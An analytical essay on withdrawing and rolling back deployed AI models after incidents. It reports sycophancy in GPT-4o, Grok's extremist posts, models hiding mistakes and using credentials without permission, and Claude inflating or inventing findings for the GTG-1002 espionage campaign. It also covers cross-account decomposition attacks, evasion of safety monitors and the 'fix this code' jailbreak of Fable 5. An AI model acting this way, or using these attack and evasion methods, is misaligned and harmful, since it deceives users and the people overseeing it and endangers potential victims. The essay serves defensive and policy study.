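The third bug was the hardest to find. Before picking a word, Claude's software narrows the choice to the most probable ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. On Google's chips, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. Since December 2024, a workaround for a related problem had accidentally hidden the bug. In late August, engineers rewrote that part of the software, believed they had fixed the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed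 when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It reversed the third change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the bug there. Anthropic first reported known causes and measures against all the problems in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared. It did not publish the share of requests affected by the second and third bugs.

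### Grok's extremist posts of July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had brought old instructions back into use. Engineers removed lines from the instructions and ran experiments to find the ones responsible. One was an instruction to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts. Another was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

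xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. The company then paused Grok's replies, deleted the old code and restructured the system. It published no figure for the share of replies affected. Since it had noticed the problem hours earlier, part of the delay must have come from investigating or deciding while the bot went on posting in public. Pausing the replies first would have cost X very little.

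Other evidence suggests that xAI's explanation is incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (Maginative, 2025) reports that Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. If he was right, deleting a few lines removed only the trigger, and the underlying problem remained in the model.

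A few days later, the newly released Grok 4 had a related problem. The programmer Willison (2025) recorded on his blog that when users asked for its surname, it ran a web search that could return the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI adjusted the prompts and left the model in service.

| Incident | Share affected | Time to detect | Time to fix | Response | Would a narrower response have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
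| GPT-4 nonsense, February 2024 | Not published | Not published | At most 7.5 hours from the first notice | Software fix | The response was already narrow |
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 3 days from the start of release | About 2 days | New system prompt, then rollback of the model | Only in part, because the fault was in the weights |
| Three Anthropic bugs, August–September 2025 | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests for the first; not published for the others | About 3 weeks for the first | Until 2–18 September, depending on bug and platform | Repairs and rollbacks of server software | The response was already narrow, but slow |
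| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Not published | By the next morning | Replies paused after 16 hours | Suspension on X, then removal of instructions | Probably, once engineers knew which lines to remove |

### A second series at Anthropic in 2026

Claude Code users complained again in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning because long pauses had made it look frozen. Users preferred better answers, so Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed this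 on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, then removed it four days later after finding that it hurt code quality.

Developers who used the same models through the API had none of these problems, so the weights were sound, and Anthropic could leave the models in service while it repaired the product built on them.

### Releasing a change in stages

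Staged release is meant to find a fault while it affects few people. The provider first tests the new and current versions on the same questions and compares their scores. Employees then use the new version for their own work. Next, the provider gives it to a small, randomly chosen canary group, while everyone else keeps the old version. Because the choice is random, a large difference in errors or complaints between the two groups probably comes from the change. If nothing looks wrong after a waiting period, the provider widens the canary group in steps.

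How large the group has to be depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose that a share p₁ of answers from the old version draws a complaint, and a share p₂ of answers from the new one. For the difference to be three times its standard error, a measure of how much it varies by chance, each group needs about this many answers:

n = 9 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of degraded ones. If a fault degrades 16% of answers, as the routing bug did in its worst hour, complaints rise from 1% to 2.44%, and about 1,500 answers per group are enough to detect the increase. If it degrades 0.8%, as the same bug did at first, complaints rise only to 1.07%, and each group needs about 356,000 answers. The complaint rates are invented, and real groups would have to be larger still if the bad answers went mostly to the same few users. But the calculation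 shows how a small fault can go unnoticed among ordinary complaints for weeks.

Comparing a new version with the previous one also helps only if the provider acts on the result. When OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, the new version made more factual errors and scored lower on health questions in the company's own tests. Infobae reported that the score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100, and the score on mental health situations from 51.7 to 48.7. The second result has a standard error of about one point, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. After the flattery episode, OpenAI had promised to treat problems such as hallucination as reasons to block a release. It evidently doesn't block a release for every decline, and the new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model.

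### Rolling a change back

To roll back a model, the provider first stops releasing other changes so that they don't affect engineers' measurements. It then loads the weights of the last working version on some of its servers, along with the matching software and prompts, and sends those servers a small share of the traffic. If the answers look right, it moves users over in batches until the faulty version receives no requests. Rolling back a system prompt or a server setting takes fewer steps because the weights stay in place.

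OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems. It had some reason for caution because, according to OpenAI (2024), a rollback in June 2024 prompted by one fault in its serving software caused other faults, and at one point most requests to ChatGPT failed. The infrastructure had changed since the older version was last in use. A provider that expects to need an emergency rollback should therefore rehearse it on the current infrastructure. This is also the practical argument for Scher's requirement that companies test their fallbacks.

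Engineers may also not know which parts of a working system are hiding faults in other parts, as Anthropic's removal of its old workaround illustrates. Rolling back one component on its own can therefore expose a previously hidden fault.

### Why diagnosis takes so long

Engineers usually look for a bug by finding what changed just before the trouble began and undoing that change to see whether the trouble stops. This method fails when faults overlap. When Anthropic restored Claude Code's old reasoning setting on 7 April 2026, the bug that erased earlier reasoning was still active, so some users would have kept complaining even though the repair was correct. Six days after the company fixed that bug, it introduced the harmful prompt. Each fault also affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like random variation.

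The same happened in 2025. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the change in traffic, but Anthropic did not connect the two at first because the change was routine. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers often could not examine the faulty answers.

Tests can delay diagnosis too, if they miss what users are complaining about. Anthropic's tests in 2025 did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from a single mistake and still completed the task. In 2026 two unrelated internal experiments hid the reasoning bug from staff, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bad line in the system prompt had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers saw a 3% drop on one test only when they ran a broader set while removing lines one at a time.

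OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o was more basic. It trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and also included those ratings among the measures in its trial with users. A model that learns to win approval by flattering people will do well in such a trial because of that flaw. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers who thought the model felt off were useful because their judgement did not depend on the ratings.

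### When a bug becomes an emergency

Most chatbot bugs are a nuisance, and the company has time to find the cause. But the same bug can be dangerous where people or machines act on the answers without checking them. A slight decline in quality may be more dangerous there than obvious nonsense, because hospital staff will stop using a dosing assistant that gives them gibberish but may well accept a plausible wrong answer. Even a 0.8% fault rate could justify switching the hospital to a fallback model before anyone knows the cause, while millions of other people keep using the faulty version.

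The provider has to know which customers these are. In the February 2025 outage, OpenAI cut off some free users first to stabilise the service and then gradually restored paying ones. That is a sensible way to protect revenue and may also protect many businesses, but the amount a customer pays is only a rough guide to what would happen if that customer got bad answers.

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users was closer to an emergency than the word "flattery" suggests. According to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. With 500 million weekly users, one seriously harmful answer per 100,000 people would mean 5,000 such answers a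 week. OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not focusing on such personal uses. If it had been, it could have started the rollback on Sunday night, along with the prompt change.

A bug that disables a safeguard must be judged differently, because ordinary complaints and quality scores don't measure how serious it is. If the filter against help with biological weapons stops working, the provider should suspend the requests the filter was meant to check, or the whole model if it cannot separate them, until the filter works again. This is justified even without evidence of misuse. The interruption can be short, since the weights are sound and engineers need only restore one component.

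Some safeguards fail during training, where no such repair is possible. One of these is monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), for signs that it intends to misbehave. If training punishes a model for what it writes in its CoT, it may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed the CoT to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

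People dispute how much damage it did. One commenter pointed out that the affected episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer and some science problems, where the reward should depend only on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that an AI grader would naturally mark down a model that wrote about cheating. The post concedes that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its case for the model's safety.

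The error would have taken little effort to find. The post suggests that a reviewer could have checked 100 random examples of what the reward calculation received. Because the error affected 8% of episodes, the chance of this check missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. But a separate, earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it.

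None of this made Claude's answers visibly worse, so it gave Anthropic no reason for an emergency withdrawal, but it complicates the choice of a fallback model. If a newer Claude model came under suspicion, investigators would want to trust its written reasoning, and the two older models affected by the same error would be obvious replacements.

### Misaligned behaviour from training errors

A training error can also give a model an aim or a habit that nobody intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It scored well while the coin stayed there, because running to the right also collected the coin.

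A language model may learn to pursue whatever its training rewards instead of doing the task well. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI try to measure this pursuit of reward by instilling contrasting beliefs in a model about what earns reward. They reason that a model mainly pursuing reward should change its behaviour when those beliefs change.

OpenAI accidentally obtained unusually clear evidence of how a rewarded habit spreads. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often in its answers as in the rest.

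OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks during training. In 76% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The reward applied only when the model was given the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI also found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training with or without them. Some of the model's own answers then went into later training data, which reinforced the habit.

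The goblin habit is harmless, and the study doesn't show that a dangerous habit would spread as easily. But the spread didn't depend on the word being harmless, and training has produced more worrying habits too. OpenAI said the message boards of July 2026 arose because rewards for official teamwork had also encouraged unofficial teamwork. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) reported that the company introduced a formal process in September for investigating and publishing unexpected behaviour.

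A provider that discovers such a habit in a model already in use has the same options as with a backdoor. It can suppress the habit with a prompt or a filter while it retrains the model, or go back to a version from before the error. A prompt is enough to suppress the goblin habit, but it would be a poor defence against a model that uses other people's passwords. In that case, the provider should at least take away the model's tools until it has a sound version, and it may not have one ready. OpenAI removed the reward for goblins from its training, but by the time it found the cause, it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, which came out with the same habit.

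## AI-assisted attacks spread over many accounts and models

In the fourth threat that Scher describes in *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, people do harm with a model that is working as intended, in a way that is "difficult to localize and target". To stop them, the provider needs to know who they are. Rolling back to the previous version would not fix anything, and training the model to be worse at programming would hurt everyone who uses that skill honestly.

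### Why providers normally close accounts

When people misuse a hosted model, the provider normally closes their accounts. This takes effect immediately and doesn't disrupt other customers. Because every request comes through an account, the provider can scan traffic for signs of misuse and have staff examine suspicious accounts. Staff can then look for other accounts that share a payment method, a network address or an unusual pattern of activity.

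Misuse is also too common for a more drastic response to be routine. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, lists 37 labels for tracked groups or operations under a misuse report Anthropic published in September 2026. If Anthropic had withdrawn its models over each of them, customers could hardly have relied on its service.

Closing accounts works poorly against an attacker who has thousands of them, or who splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless. The attacker can also spread the requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole task. Another option is to have a weaker model run the attack and send the hosted model only the parts the weaker model cannot do.

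### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025, the company discovered that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsors the group. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

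The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and only the software kept track of the whole attack. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack on it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the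 operators had to check everything.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack because of its persistence. Over the next ten days it investigated the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not report withdrawing the model. Keeping the model available was reasonable because one group was responsible and Anthropic could find its accounts. Still, ten days is a long time when one stage of an attack takes a few hours. Bans also don't remove the access attackers already have to victims' networks, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed some of that access to other teams.

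Some security specialists were sceptical of the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised it for leaving out indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Anthropic says in the report that it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which may have helped them but does not let outsiders check the report's claims.

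Beaumont's criticism therefore seems fair. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Tentler's doubt is less convincing. Anthropic describes a well-resourced group that had built its own software to direct Claude, which few ordinary users have. Even so, only a handful of the break-ins are known to have succeeded, and Claude made the sort of mistakes that ordinary users complain about.

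### What models can do on a simulated network

Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, make it more plausible that AI could hack for long stretches on its own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

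In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both models then considerably exceeded that trend. In an earlier AISI test, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

The simulated networks were small and had no active defences, and the attacker already had a way in, so the success rates would probably be lower against a well-run company. They also can't be used to confirm what Claude did for GTG-1002 the year before. But a model that can work through 32 steps by itself leaves a human attacker with much less to do, and one person could run several such attacks at once.

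### How many accounts one network can run

Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts that GTG-1002 used. Its best evidence on the scale of account fraud comes from a different offence, the copying of its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was nearly 700 exchanges per account, a number that a busy programmer might also reach.

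The companies reached Claude through proxy services that resell access to it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

The figures come only from Anthropic, as none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic also used the figures to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. However, it is well placed to count accounts on its own service, and the exact total matters less here than the fact that one network could run thousands of accounts at once.

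Bans can still hurt such a network, even if it replaces every account it loses, because the sooner accounts are banned, the more it must open each day to stay the same size. A network of 20,000 accounts needs 2,000 new ones a day if each lasts ten days, but 20,000 a day if each lasts one. Faster detection therefore makes the fraud harder to sustain, provided that opening an account takes some money or effort. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

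Anthropic attributed the copying to particular companies partly through network addresses and technical data attached to the requests. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

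A break-in spread over many accounts would probably be harder to detect than an attempt to copy a model. Copying a model takes enormous numbers of similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities, and this repetition is visible even across many accounts. At its peak, by contrast, GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests for many different tasks. If an attacker spread that many requests over 20,000 accounts, most accounts would send one request or none, and the provider would learn almost nothing from any single account's history.

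Attackers who use several providers hide more of the evidence. Anthropic said it could see only how GTG-1002 used Claude, so it would have missed any work the group gave to other models. It now shares technical signs of account fraud with other AI companies and cloud providers. An attacker who loses access to one model may also switch to another. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by the security company Cisco Talos, reports that one attacker gave up on a restricted model and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task without question.

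### A weaker model that calls on a stronger one

Scher imagined a weaker AI using a stronger one, with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, sending requests to GPT-4 as part of an attempted takeover. A few months later, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether such a pair could do harm that neither model would or could do alone.

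One of their tasks was to write code with a deliberate security flaw. The hosted Claude 3 models nearly always refused, while most of the open models agreed but often lacked the skill. The researchers therefore asked Claude for ordinary, secure code and had an open model add the flaw. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded and Llama 2 70B-chat succeeded in about 3% of cases at best, but together they succeeded in 43%. Asking for secure code is legitimate, so Claude's safeguards had not failed.

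GPT-4 judged these results, and the tasks were artificial. But the researchers saw the same pattern in a test with explicit images, which they judged themselves without knowing which system had made each one. When the scene was unrealistic, such as lunch in space, a weak and a strong image model together produced what the researchers wanted in 30% of cases, compared with at most 2% for either model alone. The gain was sometimes smaller. Another open model, Mistral 7B, wrote the flawed code in 24% of cases on its own, and adding Claude roughly doubled that rate.

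In those experiments, the researchers largely decided how to divide the work. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, let the weaker model divide it, which is closer to what Scher had in mind. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone. It solved 37–40% when it split each exercise into pieces, gave them to instances of the stronger GPT-5.2 as ordinary engineering work, and combined the answers. The GPT-5.2 instances never saw the full task.

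The supervisor was following the researchers' orders, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI would try this for its own ends. The result does suggest that a model too weak to carry out an attack can still supervise one.

### Looking for the pieces across accounts

Most safety monitors assess one conversation at a time. Brown and colleagues found that such a monitor caught almost every attack that was split into steps within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts. On average, it caught the single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still gaining access, whereas a distributed attack could be nearly finished before the monitor detected it.

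Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each new request is. The system turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar conversations from other users. It sends the request to a second model if the request is suspicious but not bad enough to refuse, or if the group contains several moderately suspicious conversations. The second model reads the group's most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

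The researchers hid distributed attacks in ordinary traffic and compared this system with a monitor that judged each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
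| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The ordinary monitor did much better here than in the first test, so the 20% is not directly comparable with these figures. The test also counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked even one harmful request, although a real attacker might continue from another account. Comparing accounts helped the monitor notice attacks about 30% earlier and added hardly any delay to about 99% of requests.

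The improvement is useful, but a third of the attacks still got through in the larger test. A false alarm rate of 1.5% would mean about 400 interruptions in 27,200 harmless conversations. On a popular service, attacks would be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that tracking requests across conversations reduced misuse, but that split-up attacks could often evade the tracking.

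Six people who could see how the new monitor worked also spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that an attacker could disguise the similarity between the pieces so the monitor put them in different groups. Brown and colleagues improved the monitor in response. To their surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to break a model's safeguards often reuse versions of the same attempt from different accounts.

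Such monitors cannot always distinguish an attack from ordinary use. If three accounts each ask a harmless technical question, they may belong to three strangers or to one attacker who will combine the answers on his own computer. The provider's records can be identical in both cases, so analysing them cannot reveal which is true. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitoring policies in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. When accounts could not be linked, every policy either failed to stop attacks or blocked too many ordinary requests. They concluded that a provider also needs other measures, such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for opening new accounts.

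Sun and colleagues assumed a careful attacker whose requests look just like other people's. Real attackers are often less careful. GTG-1002 drew attention because its attacks went on for so long, and DeepSeek allegedly paid for its accounts in ways that connected them. Monitoring across accounts is therefore worth having, but a lack of alarms does not rule out a distributed attack. Requiring proof of identity would help more, but honest users would lose some privacy, and people who cannot supply it would be shut out.

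Warning the provider at the right time is difficult even when all the pieces of an attack arrive in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations, some with split-up attacks and some with injected instructions. They counted a warning as well timed only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and no later than the step that achieved the attacker's goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished split-up attacks from harmless conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but all the monitors did poorly at giving a warning within that period. A provider that is warned too late cannot get stolen data back, and one that is warned too early interrupts somebody who has not yet done anything harmful.

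### When untraceable misuse would justify withdrawal

The provider should withdraw the model in response to this threat only if severe harm is under way, the provider cannot trace most of the users responsible in time, and the model helps those users much more than the alternatives would. No provider appears to have publicly withdrawn a model for this combination of reasons. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June 2026 because of a jailbreak.

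Harm must be under way to justify an emergency withdrawal, because every capable model could be misused. AISI's results show that leading models could help an attacker, but that is mainly a reason to restrict them before release, when nobody depends on them yet. Once a model is in use, the provider needs evidence of actual attacks, perhaps from victims or the authorities. It also has to judge how quickly it can find the attackers' accounts. Taking ten days may be acceptable when spies are copying documents, but not when attackers are shutting down hospitals.

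The comparison with alternatives can decide the matter. Suppose attackers make n attempts a week, a share p of which succeed with the model and a share q with the best substitute, and each success does damage D. Withdrawing the model then prevents damage of about

n × (p − q) × D

per week. With 100 attempts a week, a success rate of 40% and damage of $5 million each time, withdrawal prevents $175 million a week if the best substitute succeeds in 5% of attempts. If the substitute succeeds in 35%, withdrawal prevents only $25 million. Suppose customers lose $100 million for every week without the model. Withdrawal is then worthwhile in the first case and a mistake in the second, although the attacks are equally damaging in both.

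These numbers are invented, and q will be hard to estimate during an attack. q is likely to be lowest just after the release of a model that is well ahead of the rest, since AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models did as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If another provider hosts a similar model, that provider has to act too, or the attackers will switch to its model.

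A weaker fallback model has less ability for attackers to exploit, but switching to one may do little to stop them. In the 2024 experiment with flawed code, Llama 2 70B-chat succeeded in 39% of cases with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, and 43% with Opus, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On that task, replacing Opus with Haiku would have inconvenienced honest customers and barely affected the attacker. The gap may be much wider on long, difficult attacks, so the provider should test possible fallback models on the kind of work the attackers are doing.

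A partial withdrawal will often be better than a full one, but some of the usual limits don't suit this threat. A cap of 100 requests an hour on each account would still allow a network of 20,000 accounts two million requests an hour. A filter against hacking would miss many pieces of an attack that look like ordinary engineering. Withdrawing the model only from customers whose identity the provider has not checked makes more sense. Many honest people would lose access, and attackers could still break into an approved account, but attackers could no longer replace each lost account with a new one.

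The case for withdrawal would be stronger if the weaker model directing the attack were a rogue AI, as in Scher's example. Scher expected safe fallback to be useful mainly while AI systems run on servers that people control, but he thought it might also help against escaped AIs by cutting them off from more powerful models. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the supervising model solved none of the difficult exercises without GPT-5.2. A rogue AI that depended as heavily on a strong model would lose much of its power without access to one. Withdrawal would work only until freely available models became strong enough to replace hosted ones.

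## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because people might misuse them, although it published no evidence that anyone had. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular AI model. The order came three days after the models' release, and Anthropic shut both down the same evening. Much of what is known about the day before the order comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

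### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep attackers from using that ability.

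Fable's main safeguard is a set of filters that Anthropic calls classifiers. When one detects a dangerous request or answer, it blocks Fable's reply, sends the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Fable had this fallback from the start. The filters cover hacking, biology and chemistry. Anthropic estimates that they switch models in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

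Hacking is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk | Writing code that exploits a flaw | Block |
| Low-risk | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
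| Benign | Debugging, or fixing simple flaws | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable than for any earlier model. The margin blocks some harmless requests, but a user who bypasses the filter may still be far from obtaining anything dangerous.

Anthropic also trained Fable to refuse dangerous requests and keeps all traffic for 30 days so that staff can investigate jailbreaks and attacks. Forrester points out that the retention rule overrode earlier agreements not to retain some customers' data. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced safeguards for businesses in September. The company says these protect privacy as well as zero retention would, while still letting it police misuse.

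### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, so an attacker could use the same technique to write malware, break into a network and hide the traces. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get through the safety margin but unlock nothing likely to be harmful. It put every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June in this category.

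According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers from the company, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. But AISI had made some progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. Soon after launch, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not accept his examples as a real bypass.

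Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous. A technique that only revealed unknown flaws in banking software would be narrow, but it could do enormous damage. A jailbreak's breadth therefore has to be weighed together with what it unlocks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers.

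### What the Amazon researchers found

The finding that led to the order came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The most detailed public description is by Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

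In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding somewhat more serious than Moussouris's summary suggests.

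Moussouris saw nothing wrong with the model's behaviour, because defenders need AI that can fix a flaw and check that the repair works. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to discover where a program is weak. Both are right, and the request does not show whether the person owns the code or wants to break into somebody else's copy of it.

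### From Amazon's warning to the order

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, according to two people familiar with the company who spoke to Fortune (2026). They said he also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that day, and stressed that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models worried him.

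Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which also relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. According to The Decoder, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then called a meeting of senior White House officials.

The government and Anthropic describe their talks differently. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, puts the effort at nearly 24 hours. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing an unexplained national security threat. A source familiar with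 Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had mentioned such a threat before. Both accounts could be partly true if officials spent the morning discussing a jailbreak without calling it a threat to national security.

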